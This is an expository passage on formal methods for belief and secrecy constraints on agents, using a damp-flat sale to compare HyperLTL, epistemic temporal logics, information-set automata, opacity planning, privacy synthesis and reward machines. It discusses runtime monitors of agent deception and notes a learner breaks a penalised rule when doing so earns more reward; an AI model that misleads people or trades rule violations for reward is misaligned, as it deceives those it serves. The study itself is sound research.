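Two estate agencies each record the sale of a damp flat. In both recordings, the seller has one turn to speak and says nothing. The agencies differ only in how they handle dry flats. At the silent agency, sellers never mention damp. At the reassuring agency, sellers say "no damp" when a flat is dry and nothing when it is damp. Buyers know these habits.

The two recordings are identical, but the rule G ¬K_h d, that the buyer must never come to know the flat is damp, holds only at the silent agency. Silence there is consistent with both a damp flat and a dry one, so the buyer does not know d. At the reassuring agency, silence is consistent only with a damp flat, so the buyer knows d.

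The false-belief rule X G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d) gives the opposite verdicts if buyers assume that flats are dry unless they learn otherwise. Silence then leaves the first buyer with a false belief and corrects the second buyer's.

| Agency | Seller's message in a dry flat | G ¬K_h d on the recording | X G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d) on the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | none | holds | fails |
| Reassuring | "no damp" | fails | holds |

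No formula of ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL) about the damp and the messages can reproduce either column. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and a system satisfies it when every run does. The two recordings contain the same facts at every moment, so any such formula has the same truth value on both. Van der Meyden and Vardi (2013) write in *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* that knowledge arises from the position of a run "within the collection of all possible runs".

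Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on a whole set of runs. Belief constraints are hyperproperties, so both a training signal for one and a monitor that enforces it at runtime must draw on several runs or on a model of them.

### Comparing runs in HyperLTL

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extends LTL so that one formula can refer to several runs. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers, ∀π ("for every run π") or ∃π ("for some run π"). After these comes an LTL formula in which each basic fact is labelled with a run, so d_π means that the flat is damp on run π. All the named runs advance together, and X moves each one forward a step.

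The older branching-time logic CTL* also has quantifiers over runs, but it cannot express such comparisons. Each new quantifier replaces the current run, so a formula can never refer to two runs at once.

Write π =_h π′ when two runs agree at every moment on everything the buyer can observe. Secrecy about the damp is then

∀π ∃π′ (π =_h π′ ∧ (d_π ↔ ¬d_π′)),

for every run there is another that looks the same to the buyer and differs on the damp. Kupferman, Leshkowitz and Shamash Halevy (2024), in *Synthesis with Privacy Against an Observer*, use a formula of this shape for any secret that LTL can express. Replacing the last bracket with ¬d_π′ gives the one-sided rule, which in the flat sale is equivalent to requiring G ¬K_h d on every run. At the silent agency, the silent sale of a dry flat is the partner that the silent sale of a damp flat needs. At the reassuring agency there is no such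 partner.

HyperLTL has no belief operator, but a designer can write the plausibility of each run into its states as an ordinary fact. Once the seller has spoken, the false-belief rule becomes

Suppose an agent must not leave an observer h believing that d is false when d is true. This constraint cannot be checked on a single run, because h's beliefs depend on which other runs h cannot distinguish from the actual one and how plausible those runs are. If h believes whatever holds on all the most plausible of the runs h cannot distinguish, the constraint is ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ ((d_π ∧ ¬d_π′ ∧ π =_h π′) → (d_π″ ∧ π =_h π″ ∧ π″ is at least as plausible as π′)). Whenever d is true on π and false on a run π′ that h cannot distinguish from π, there must be a third run π″ that h also cannot distinguish from π, where d is true and which is at least as plausible as π′. Checking this requires comparing π with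 other runs, and a record of π alone does not contain them or their plausibility.

Whenever a run with a damp flat and a run with a dry flat look the same to the buyer, some run with a damp flat must also look the same and be at least as plausible as the run with the dry flat. The flat then can't be dry in all of the buyer's most plausible runs.

Whether a formula still holds when an agent narrows its behaviour depends on the order of its quantifiers. A formula with only ∀ quantifiers still holds after runs are removed, because there are fewer pairs to compare, but one with ∃ after ∀ may not, because a removed run may have been the only match for a remaining one. Clarkson and colleagues formalise a ∀∀ rule called observational determinism, which requires any two runs that start the same for the observer to look the same throughout. If the full set of sales that the rules permit satisfies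 it, so does every policy within those rules. In the flat sale it also guarantees secrecy, since damp and dry flats both occur whatever the seller does. But it requires the seller to say the same thing every time, so it forbids even tossing a coin to choose between "damp" and "no damp", although the coin reveals nothing about the flat.

A seller cannot sell without revealing something, because accepting or refusing an offer shows whether it meets the reserve price. Clarkson and colleagues treat a similar case, a password checker that must reveal whether a password is correct. Their solution requires two runs to look alike only when the fact the system may release is the same in both. For the flat, two sales with the same offer would have to look alike if the offer meets the reserve in both or in neither.

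Checking observational determinism takes memory logarithmic in the size of the system, while checking the ∀∃ and ∀∀∃ policies that Clarkson and colleagues consider takes polynomial memory. Their 2014 prototype checked systems of up to 10 states in about ten seconds or less, but did not scale to systems of up to 1,000 states.

### What each family of logics misses

Knowledge operators and run quantifiers both relate one run to others, but they are not interchangeable. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) compares KCTL*, which is CTL* with knowledge operators for observers who remember everything and can count steps, with HyperCTL*, which extends HyperLTL by allowing run quantifiers inside temporal operators. The paper proves that each logic can express something the other cannot, even about systems with finitely many states.

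HyperCTL* cannot express some secrecy rules about facts that change. Let p mean that the seller currently has a rival bidder, and suppose the buyer sees nothing but a calendar. The rule

X G ¬K_h ¬p

requires that on no day after the first does the buyer know that there is no rival. For every such day, some run must have a rival on that day, and different days may need different runs. HyperLTL has to choose its runs before it considers the days, so a formula with five quantifiers can provide at most five runs, while the sale may last any number of days. HyperCTL* can choose a run later, but only from those that share the history of the run it introduced last. It cannot go back to a run that branched off earlier.

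Bozzelli and colleagues prove this for the negation of the rule, which suffices because both logics allow negation. For each n they build two systems with n + 1 runs. In terms of the flat sale, the first system has, for every day after the first, a run with a rival on that day. The second has a critical day on which no run has a rival. A HyperCTL* formula shorter than n cannot refer to all the runs at once, so it always leaves out some run that could have had the rival on the critical day. The systems are built so that the formula's truth value does not depend on whether that run had one.

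KCTL* has difficulty comparing how two runs continue. Bozzelli and colleagues give an example that can be restated with a seller who receives calls from a buyer. It requires two runs such that the seller answers every call on the first run up to some moment, fails to answer on the second run at that moment, and always treats the buyer the same way on both runs after that. KCTL* cannot express this requirement. The operator K_h moves from the present run to others that have looked the same so far, but the formula inside the operator then concerns only the new run, so it cannot match the two futures step by step.

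Bozzelli and colleagues then extend HyperCTL* with operators for the past and with a quantifier ∀ᴳ that ranges over all runs from the start, including those that branched off earlier. In the extended logic, K_h φ on a run x becomes

∀ᴳy (x and y have looked the same to h so far → φ holds on y).

The extended logic contains both KCTL* and HyperCTL*. Model checking remains decidable, but its worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The logic can also express a stricter kind of secrecy, which requires that whenever the secret is true, all runs have looked the same to the observer so far. Bozzelli and colleagues conjecture that neither KCTL* nor HyperCTL* can express this.

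### Why an earlier theorem reached the opposite conclusion

Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) proved that HyperCTL, their name for the same style of logic, can express everything that linear-time epistemic logic can when observers can count steps. Clarkson and colleagues repeat the theorem for HyperLTL. Both results are correct because they define the range of a run quantifier differently.

Bozzelli and colleagues let the system's states determine every basic fact. Finkbeiner and colleagues also allow a formula to mention facts that are absent from the system, and they leave the truth of those facts open. The quantifier ∀π then ranges over every run combined with every possible pattern of truth values for the extra facts. Such a pattern can mark a day, so choosing a run can also choose a moment.

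With an extra fact t, the rule about the rival bidder becomes

∀π ∃π′ (X F t_π → X F (t_π ∧ p_π′)).

For every way t can mark the days after the first, some run must have a rival on a marked day. One pattern marks only day 17, so some run must have a rival on day 17, and the same holds for each of the other days after the first. The formula now fixes the day first and then the run with the rival, an order that HyperLTL cannot express without the extra fact.

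The general proof of Finkbeiner and colleagues uses two extra facts. One marks the moments when the formula asserts that the observer knows something, and the other marks how long another run must have looked the same to count as a possibility for the observer. Bozzelli and colleagues themselves note that the linear-time part of KCTL* can be expressed in HyperCTL* under this more generous semantics. A designer should therefore check which semantics a HyperLTL tool implements before translating a rule about a changing secret into it.

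### Observers who know the policy and observers who do not

The buyers at the two agencies know the sellers' habits. A first-time buyer might not. Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, call these two assumptions the informed and the uninformed semantics. Let σ be the seller's policy, Runs the set of all runs that the rules of the sale allow, and out(σ) the set of runs that can occur when the seller follows σ. Then K_h φ is true at moment i of run π

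- under the informed semantics, if φ is true at moment i of every run in out(σ) that has looked the same to h as π so far;
- under the uninformed semantics, if φ is true at moment i of every run in Runs that has looked the same to h as π so far.

Suppose the seller follows the reassuring agency's policy and stays silent only when the flat is damp. The rules allow six runs, one for each combination of a damp or dry flat with the three possible messages. The policy allows two of these. After silence, an informed buyer considers only one run possible, and the flat is damp in that run, so the buyer knows d. An uninformed buyer also considers it possible that the seller stayed silent about a dry flat, and so learns nothing.

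Maubert and Murano observe that the epistemic extensions of alternating-time logic they know of use the uninformed semantics. Work on synthesis, the automatic construction of a policy that satisfies a given formula, has tended to use the informed semantics. For example, van der Meyden and Vardi evaluate knowledge over the runs that the constructed policy generates. The formulas look the same under both semantics, so a designer who combines a secrecy rule written for one with a decidability result proved for the other may get a guarantee about the wrong observer.

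Assuming an informed observer is cautious for secrecy, because every run in out(σ) is also in Runs, so an informed buyer can rule out at least as much as an uninformed one. It is not cautious for false belief. An informed buyer recognises the reassuring agency's silence as a sign of damp, while an uninformed buyer who assumes that flats are dry goes on believing it. A designer who tests the false-belief rule only with informed buyers would approve a policy that leaves newcomers mistaken.

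Under the uninformed semantics, the seller also does not know their own policy. A seller who will certainly say "no damp" is still treated as considering runs in which they say something else. This matters for a rule that depends on what the seller knew would happen. Maubert and Murano point out that if policies and observations stay fixed, letting agents remember their own past actions has the same effect as letting them know their own policy.

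An observer can also draw conclusions from knowing which specification a system satisfies. Kupferman and colleagues give an abstract example, adapted here to the flat sale. The seller's instructions require a sign on the door exactly when the flat is damp, unless it rains every day forever. The buyer sees the sign but not the weather. A buyer who knows only that the present sale complied with the instructions can conclude nothing from the sign, because the instructions allow it to be wrong if the rain never ends. But the seller must decide at the start whether to put up the sign and does not control the rain, so the only policy that guarantees compliance is to put it up exactly when the flat is damp. A buyer who knows that the seller's policy guarantees compliance can therefore tell from the sign whether the flat is damp, without seeing the policy.

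The example relies on an exception that the seller can never safely use. Kupferman and colleagues leave open whether the gap between these two observers also arises for specifications without such a redundant part. Still, the example suggests that publishing an agent's rules can reveal secrets even when its policy stays private.

### Finding a policy under each assumption

The choice of semantics also affects whether an algorithm can find a policy that keeps the rule. Maubert and Murano consider this synthesis problem for several agents with different views who must satisfy a formula of knowledge and time. They state that the problem is undecidable under the informed semantics, even when the agents form a hierarchy in which each sees at least as much as the next, and they credit this result to van der Meyden and Wilke. They prove that the problem is decidable for such hierarchies under the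 uninformed semantics, which strengthens a result Puchala sketched in 2010.

The difference affects how an algorithm searches for a policy. Under the uninformed semantics, whether the buyer knows d after a given conversation does not depend on the seller's policy, so an algorithm can find every conversation that leaves the buyer knowing d and then look for a policy that avoids them. Under the informed semantics, the set of such conversations changes with each candidate policy, so the algorithm cannot determine that set before considering a policy.

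Synthesis is also decidable in some cases under the informed semantics. Van der Meyden and Vardi show that it is decidable for a single agent when the formula concerns that agent's own knowledge, and that it is no harder in the worst case than synthesis for an agent who sees everything. They also report later results showing that synthesis for several agents is decidable in environments where all communication is by broadcast, and for hierarchies if knowledge operators occur only positively, that is, not under a negation. A duty to inform, such as F K_h d, meets this last condition, but the secrecy rule G ¬K_h d does not.

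Kupferman and colleagues study a setting closer to the flat sale, with one system that sees everything and an observer who only watches. The specification and the secret are LTL formulas, and the system may hide some signals from the observer.

| What the observer knows | Finding a system that keeps the secret |
|---|---|
| only the visible signals | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| also that the run satisfies the specification | 2EXPTIME-complete |
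| also the system itself | open, suspected undecidable |

Synthesis in the first two cases is no harder in the worst case than synthesis without a secret. In the third case, an algorithm can still check a given system, using at most exponential memory. They suspect that synthesis is undecidable in this case because secrecy then takes the ∀∃ form above, and synthesis from HyperLTL formulas of that form is undecidable in general.

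They also describe a way to obtain evidence from a single run. As it runs, the system produces a certificate, which is an alternative version of the hidden facts that fits everything the observer sees but gives the secret the opposite value. One can then check the actual run and the alternative together with an ordinary LTL formula. The alternative need not be something the system would ever do, so the certificate protects only against an observer who knows nothing about the system. The system also has to produce the certificate step by step, without seeing the future. For example, if the secret is whether each hidden output matches the *next* input, the observer can never tell, but no system can certify this, because it would have to predict the inputs.

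### When the policy is still changing

The policy σ changes during training, and for an informed observer out(σ) changes with it. Suppose a learning seller is not allowed to lie. Buyers always know its current policy, initially lean neither way on whether a flat is damp, and pay the same prices as in the first section. At first the seller always stays silent, which earns it 190,000 per flat and keeps the damp secret.

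The seller then discovers that saying "no damp" in dry flats earns 200,000. It is still silent in damp flats, but that silence now reveals the damp, so buyers of those flats pay 180,000. The secrecy rule therefore fails on a transcript that satisfied it before the update, and any verdict the designer stored with that transcript is out of date. Penalising the conversation in which the violation occurs would wrongly discourage silence in damp flats, when the leak comes from what the seller started to say in dry ones.

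Random exploration hides the problem when the rule uses K. K requires certainty, so G ¬K_h d holds as long as the seller is occasionally silent in a dry flat. The formula becomes false only when the probability of that silence reaches exactly zero, so checking it gives no warning as training approaches a policy that leaks. Halpern and O'Neill's probabilistic secrecy would detect the change from the start.

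Real observers often learn a policy from experience, so their picture of it can be out of date. Suppose buyers have learned that a seller says "damp" in damp flats and stays silent in dry ones. An update then makes the seller silent in every flat. The next buyer of a damp flat hears nothing and concludes that it is dry. The uninformed semantics does not describe this buyer, because the buyer has drawn a conclusion from silence. The informed semantics does not either, because the buyer is reasoning from the old policy, under which the actual run was impossible. To catch the false belief, a designer has to use B_h with a ranking that places the old policy's runs highest, and specify how quickly buyers notice that the policy has changed.

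## Turning a belief constraint into an automaton

If what the observer considers possible stays fixed while the agent learns, a finite automaton can track what the observer knows and detect when a rule is violated. This condition holds when the observer does not know the agent's policy. If the observer did know it, each policy update would change what the observer considers possible, and the automaton would be out of date.

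### The information-set construction

To track what a buyer with perfect recall can conclude about the present, the automaton only has to store the information set, which is the set of present states the buyer considers possible. It doesn't need the full history, which grows at every step, because two histories that produce the same information set lead to the same conclusions about the present, whatever the buyer sees next. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) extends the idea to observers whose ability to observe changes, such as a buyer who borrows a damp meter halfway through a viewing. The automaton must then also store what the observer is currently able to observe.

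Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, sets out the construction in full. In outline:

1. Start with the set of states in which the observer thinks the system may begin.
2. After each observation o, replace the information set I with I′ = {s′ : some s in I has a transition to s′ that the observer sees as o}.
3. Pair the information set with the true state s, which changes as the environment dictates. The observer does not see s, but it determines which observations can come next, and some rules mention facts as well as knowledge.
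4. Mark every pair (s, I) at which the rule fails. K_h φ is true at a pair when φ is true at every state in I.

The rule G ¬K_h φ now means "never enter a marked pair". Planners and learning algorithms can treat this like any other rule about states to avoid.

Bollig first deletes every state from which the system has no permitted way to continue. If such a state stayed in the set, the observer would seem less certain than they really are, and the automaton could miss a leak.

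### Three messages through the automaton

The four worlds of the flat sale have 15 non-empty subsets, each of which is a possible information set. The true world always belongs to the information set, and each world belongs to eight of the sets, so there are 32 pairs of a true world and an information set. The secrecy rule G ¬(K_h r ∨ K_h ¬r) forbids the eight pairs in which the reserve is low in every world of the set or in none of them.

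In the original sale the seller can say anything in any world, so no message removes a world and the buyer's information set never changes. Suppose instead that the estate agency checks every statement and passes on only true ones, and the buyer knows this. The seller has three turns. On each, the seller can remark on the weather, say "the flat is damp", or say "the reserve reflects the flat's condition", meaning that the reserve is low if the flat is damp and not low if it is dry. The last statement is true in w1 and w4. If w1 is the true world, one possible conversation is:

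| Message | Information set afterwards | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | {w1, w2, w3, w4} | no |
| remark on the weather | {w1, w2, w3, w4} | no |
| "the reserve reflects the flat's condition" | {w1, w4} | no |
| "the flat is damp" | {w1} | yes |

Neither of the last two statements reveals the reserve price on its own. "The flat is damp" would leave {w1, w2} if the seller said it first, and the reserve is low in only one of those worlds. Together, the statements reveal that the reserve is low. The automaton detects this because the set {w1, w4} records what the earlier statement revealed. A seller in w1 can make either statement without breaking the rule, but not both.

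Only nine of the 32 pairs can occur in this version of the sale, and only one of those is marked. A program that builds pairs as it reaches them can therefore do much less work than one that builds all 32.

### Rules about the past and the future

A set of present states is not enough when the secret is about the past. Suppose the flat may have flooded last winter, any damage has been repaired, and the buyer must not find out that there was a flood. A repaired flat and one that never flooded are now in the same state. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) give an abstract example in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, where two observation histories lead to the same set of present states but only one reveals that a past event occurred. They run a small automaton for the formula alongside the system, and the information set then contains pairs of a system state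 and an automaton state. For the flood, this adds one bit to each state, which records whether the flat has ever flooded.

If the formula inside K is about the future, the small automaton has to guess what will happen. It must do so, for example, when the buyer must not know that the seller will eventually accept a low offer. The buyer lacks this knowledge if some pair in the information set has a possible continuation on which the seller never accepts a low offer and the automaton's guesses are all correct.

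A duty to inform can also be expressed as avoiding marked pairs if it has a deadline. Suppose the buyer must know about any flood within ten days. The automaton counts the days since the flood and marks a pair if ten days have passed and the information set still contains a state with no flood in its past. Without a deadline, there is no pair to mark, because the buyer could always find out later. Bollig and colleagues treat the same problem for hidden faults in machines. They prove that such a rule holds exactly when a monitor could be built that uses only what the observer sees, never raises a false alarm, and reports every fault by the deadline.

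### Tracking belief

For a rule about belief, the automaton stores a plausibility ranking as well as an information set. Four worlds can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed, so there are at most 300 pairs of a true world and a ranking when no message rules a world out. If hard evidence such as a damp reading can also remove worlds, the maximum rises to 496. The automaton needs the whole ranking because the lower ranks determine what the buyer will believe if evidence later removes the worlds at the top.

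In the original sale, with a trusting buyer who has no prior leaning, only three of the 75 rankings can occur: all worlds tied, dry worlds on top, or damp worlds on top. Combining these with the four possible true worlds gives 12 pairs of true world and ranking. The false-belief rule G ¬(d ∧ B_h ¬d) forbids the two pairs in which the true world is w1 or w2 and the dry worlds are on top. Checking the rule now means looking up one of 12 table entries, although the designer still has to specify how each message changes the buyer's ranking.

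### What the construction costs

A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 information sets and n·2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. Twenty states give about ten million pairs. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and the number of information sets is exponential in the number of states.

Checking a finished system can still take little memory, because one information set takes only one bit per state and an algorithm can explore the automaton without storing all of it. According to Bollig and colleagues, checking a rule about one observer is PSPACE-complete if the rule has no past operators or deadlines. If the rule has both, checking it is EXPSPACE-complete, and past operators with a single K are enough to make it that hard.

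The automaton grows steeply when a rule nests one person's knowledge inside another's. Suppose the buyer h must not find out that a rival buyer c knows about the damp, which is the rule G ¬K_h K_c d. The automaton must track what h thinks c's information set might be, so h's information set contains pairs of a world and a set for c. There are 32 such pairs and therefore more than four billion non-empty sets of them. With one more layer, the number of possible sets has about twenty billion digits. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* proves matching upper and lower bounds on the complexity of model checking for each fixed number of switches from one person's knowledge to another's, settling a question that had been open for twenty years.

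Nesting a person's knowledge inside their own adds no further exponentials. The buyer has the same information set in all the runs they cannot tell apart, so the automaton can evaluate the inner formula once and treat the result as an ordinary fact.

Rules that require knowledge are easier to check than rules that forbid it. Cohen and Lomuscio, in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, study a logic of knowledge and past time. Their upper bound is polynomial in the size of the system for positive specifications, which require knowledge, however deep the nesting, but exponential for negative specifications, which forbid it. The unnested case shows why. The rule G K_h d fails if two runs look the same to the buyer and the flat is dry on the second, and a program can search for two such runs directly. The rule G ¬K_h d fails only if the flat is damp on *every*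 run that looks the same to the buyer, so the program has to follow all of them at once. The secrecy and false-belief rules are both prohibitions, so they are among the rules that are harder to check.

### Finding a policy that keeps the rule

So far the task has been to check a given system. In *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies*, Maubert, Pinchinat and Bozzelli (2013) instead study how to find a strategy in a two-player game. They replace K with a more general operator ℝ, where ℝφ means that φ is true on every run *related* to the present one. They allow any relation that a finite-state machine can recognise, so the relation can represent which runs an observer cannot distinguish or which runs the observer finds plausible. They call conditions written with ℝ uniformity properties because each one constrains a whole set of runs.

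One of their examples is a secrecy game in which Alice sees everything and Bob sees only part of each position. Alice wins if Bob's information set never consists entirely of secret positions. As in the construction above, Bob's information set includes positions that Alice's strategy would never reach.

Their algorithm starts with the innermost ℝ in the formula. It builds the information sets for that operator into the game, replaces the operator with an ordinary fact, and moves outwards to the next one. Each round can make the game exponentially larger. When no ℝ is left, the game has an ordinary LTL objective, and standard methods can solve it.

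With at most two nested operators, finding a strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is no harder than a game with a plain LTL objective. For n > 2 nested operators, the time is a tower of n exponentials. With no limit on nesting, the problem is therefore *non-elementary*, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. The secrecy and false-belief rules have only one level of nesting, so the non-elementary result has little bearing on them.

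Repeating the same operator takes much more computation in this setting than it does for a single observer with perfect recall. The single-observer case takes less because related runs share one information set, which an arbitrary relation does not guarantee.

### Opacity as a constrained problem on a larger MDP

Game-solving methods look for strategies that always succeed. In an MDP, a designer may instead want to keep a secret as often as possible while still completing a task. Udupa and Fu (2024), in *Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency*, turn this problem into a linear program. The secret is a formula about a finished run, such as "the robot visited both the control centre and a data centre". A run is opaque if the observer cannot be certain at the end whether the secret is true.

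They first build an automaton that recognises opaque observations:

1. A transducer, which is an automaton with outputs, reads a run of the MDP and outputs what the observer sees.
2. They combine it with an automaton that determines whether the run satisfies the secret.
3. From this combination they derive two automata. One accepts every observation sequence that a run *with* the secret can produce, and the other accepts every sequence that a run *without* it can produce.
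4. They intersect the two and make the result deterministic.

The final automaton accepts an observation sequence exactly when both kinds of run could have produced it. In the sale with verified statements, only w1 allows both "the reserve reflects the flat's condition" and "the flat is damp". A sale whose reserve is not low cannot produce both statements, so the automaton rejects the sequence.

Udupa and Fu present this as an alternative to tracking the observer's information set, which they consider computationally expensive. But the standard way to make an automaton deterministic also tracks information sets, because each new state is a set of old states consistent with the input so far, so the worst case is still exponential.

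The next step is to combine the MDP with this automaton and with a second automaton that tracks the robot's task. Each state v of the larger MDP then records the true state, the progress of the task and the state of the opacity automaton. A reward R₁ pays 1 when the robot completes the task, and R₂ pays 1 if the run ends while the opacity automaton is in an accepting state. The linear program chooses numbers m(v, a), which represent how often on average the policy takes action a in state v:

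maximise Σ R₂(v, a) m(v, a)

subject to Σ P(v′ | v, a) R₁(v, a, v′) m(v, a) ≥ ε.

Here ε is the lowest acceptable probability of completing the task. Further constraints make m consistent with the dynamics by requiring the policy to leave each state as often as it enters it. In state v, the resulting policy takes action a with probability m(v, a) divided by the sum of m(v, a′) over all actions a′. The policy can therefore randomise, and its choices can depend on what the observer has already seen.

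Udupa and Fu test the method on a simulated robot in a power plant, laid out as a 6 × 6 grid. The observer watches through five sensors and a drone. The opacity automaton has 585 states and took about 90 seconds to build. The larger MDP has 7,596 states, and solving the linear program took about 52 minutes. Secrecy and the task compete:

| Required probability of completing the task | Probability of an opaque run |
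|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |

The policy achieves much of its secrecy at the low thresholds by stopping early, often ending the run once the robot has visited the secret places. Removing one of the observer's sensors also raises the probability of an opaque run, from 0.68 to 0.80 at the 0.40 threshold.

These figures assume an observer who does not know the policy, so a run can count as opaque because of an alternative run the policy would never produce. The alternative run may also be very unlikely, the weakness Halpern and O'Neill found in secrecy based on certainty.

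Minimising the same probability gives a *transparency* policy, which maximises the chance that the observer can tell whether the formula is true. This is useful when the agent has a duty to inform.

### Synthesis with privacy

Kupferman and colleagues start from LTL formulas instead of an MDP and require the system to keep its secret whatever the environment does. The designer supplies the specification, the secret, a cost for hiding each signal, and a total budget. The algorithm searches for a set of signals to hide within the budget and a system that satisfies the specification while keeping the secret.

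For each set of signals that can be hidden within the budget, the algorithm builds one automaton for the specification, one for the secret and one for the secret's negation. The last two choose the values of the hidden signals nondeterministically. The intersection of all three accepts the runs that satisfy the specification and in which what the observer sees is consistent with both the secret and its negation. Translating the formulas into automata adds one exponential to the complexity, and making the intersection deterministic adds another. The algorithm then solves a game on the resulting automaton.

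Kupferman and colleagues warn that the matching 2EXPTIME results with and without a secret make privacy look free when it is not, because the cost of handling LTL hides the cost of handling the secret. The difference appears when the inputs are deterministic automata, or when the designer limits the size of the system:

| Input and size limit | Without a secret | With a secret |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formulas, any size | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
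| LTL formulas, at most n states | in PSPACE | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Deterministic Büchi automata, any size | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Deterministic parity automata, at most n states | in NP | PSPACE-complete |

Büchi and parity automata are two standard kinds of automaton for infinite runs. The results with a secret take the set of hidden signals as given, except in the first row. The bounded problems remain hard even when the system may have only one state. Such a system has almost no choices to make, so the difficulty lies in verifying that it hides the secret. Choosing which signals to hide is a separate difficulty. Even when the system controls every signal, finding a set within budget is NP-complete for deterministic automata, but the problem takes polynomial time if the designer has already fixed the set.

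If the specification implies the secret, no system can hide the secret from an observer who knows the specification. When the secret has fixed size and the specification is a deterministic Büchi automaton, synthesis is EXPTIME-complete against such an observer but takes polynomial time against one who does not know the specification.

Designers may also want to hide a fact only under some condition. Kupferman and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that shares a resource between two users and must hide any favouritism, but only if it favours one of them. The scheduler can satisfy this rule by treating both users fairly.

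A designer with several secrets has to list each one separately, because hiding their conjunction is a weaker requirement. For example, a buyer who knows that the flat is damp but not whether the reserve is low cannot tell whether both are true, so the conjunction stays secret even though the buyer knows about the damp.

### A second track for but-for rules

None of these constructions checks whether the agent caused the observer's belief. Under a but-for rule, the agent caused the belief if it would not have arisen had the agent acted differently, so the automaton must also track what would have happened in that case. The construction below is an original sketch, not a published result. Finkbeiner and Siber have studied a more general logic that combines knowledge with counterfactuals. Bollig and colleagues report that this logic is decidable for finite-state systems but that its exact complexity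 is open.

The designer first chooses a default action for each state, such as staying silent or telling the truth about the damp. The automaton then stores four things: the true state s, the observer's ranked information set I, the state s* that the world would be in had the agent always taken the default action, and the ranked information set I* that the observer would then have. Let e stand for everything in a step that the agent does not control, such as whether a surveyor turns up, and let f be the function that determines the next state. When the agent takes action a and the default is a*, the update is:

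- Actual track: s becomes f(s, a, e), and the resulting observation updates I.
- Default track: s* becomes f(s*, a*, e), and the observation that would have resulted updates I*.

The automaton marks a combination if the buyer is mistaken on the actual track but not on the default track. With χ for d ∧ B_h ¬d, the condition is

χ(s, I) ∧ ¬χ(s*, I*).

The rule is again to avoid marked states. The seller cannot change whether the flat is damp, so both tracks share the same true world. If no message rules a world out, the flat sale therefore needs at most 4 × 75 × 75 = 22,500 combinations.

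The choice of default affects the verdicts. The first four rows below are the cases from the discussion of causation, and the fifth is new. The flat is damp in all five cases.

| Case | Default: silence | Default: say "damp" |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to a buyer with no prior leaning | violation | violation |
| Misleading truth | violation | violation |
| Silence towards a buyer who assumes flats are dry | none | violation |
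| Wrong survey | none | none |
| Lie to a buyer who assumes flats are dry | none | violation |

The last row is a serious objection to silence as the default. A buyer who already assumes that the flat is dry would be mistaken even if the seller said nothing, so the seller is allowed to lie to them. Using honesty as the default fixes this and gives the same but-for verdicts in the first four rows, but it also creates a duty to disclose and requires the seller to know whether the flat is damp.

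The construction also assumes more about the environment than an MDP provides. Both tracks use the same e, so the designer has to know how the environment would have responded to a different action under the same circumstances. An MDP gives only the probabilities of what follows each action. Suppose a surveyor visits half of all damp flats, whatever the seller says, and always wrongly reports that they are dry. Two mechanisms fit these probabilities:

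- The surveyor tosses a coin and visits on heads.
- The surveyor tosses a coin and visits on heads if the seller said "damp", but on tails if the seller said "no damp".

Suppose the seller lies and no surveyor comes. Under the first mechanism, the coin landed tails, so no surveyor would have come after an honest answer either, and the lie caused the mistake. Under the second, the coin landed heads, so an honest answer would have brought the surveyor and led to the same mistake, and the rule excuses the lie. Data on what follows each message cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, so the designer has to assume one. The natural assumption is that the surveyor's coin has nothing to do with what the seller says.

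In a long conversation, the default track must also predict how the buyer would have replied to things the seller never said. A designer can avoid this by restarting the default track from the actual state on every turn, so that it looks only one step ahead. But then a seller who bribes the surveyor on Monday escapes blame for the false report on Wednesday, because the buyer is not yet mistaken on Monday, and by Wednesday the restarted track also contains the bribed surveyor.

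## Training with a reward derived from the constraint

The automaton from the previous section marks each moment when a belief rule fails. The easiest way to use these marks in training is to subtract a penalty from the learner's reward at each one. Standard learning algorithms can handle this, but the learner will still break the rule whenever doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

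### Running the automaton beside the environment

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) takes its central idea from *Star Wars*, where a restraining bolt limits what a droid can do. The learner observes some features of the world and has its own rewards. A separate component, the bolt, observes other features and holds a list of pairs (φ, r), where φ is a temporal formula about finite runs and r is a reward. In one example, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party perceives only where items and people are. The bolt also has access to each guest's identity and age and to what they have already received. It rewards the robot for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors.

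The bolt works as follows:

1. It translates each formula φ into a deterministic automaton.
2. It runs the automata beside the environment.
3. It gives the learner the current state of each automaton as an extra input.
4. Whenever the automaton for φ is in an accepting state, it adds r to the learner's reward.

The extra reward depends on the whole run so far, which an MDP does not allow. But it becomes an ordinary reward in a larger MDP that also records the states of the automata, as in Udupa and Fu's method. An optimal policy for the larger MDP is also optimal for the original problem, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning apply. The learner does not need access to the formulas or the bolt's features. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, credit Toro Icarte and colleagues with a similar device, the reward machine, which is a single automaton whose state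 determines the reward.

In the sale where the agency passes on only true statements, the reward machine for the secrecy rule has one state for each of the nine reachable pairs of a true world and an information set. It subtracts a penalty when it enters the state for the one marked pair. If the learner saw only the true world and the number of turns remaining, it could not tell on the last turn in w1 whether saying "the flat is damp" would be harmless or would complete a leak. It therefore also has to receive the information set.

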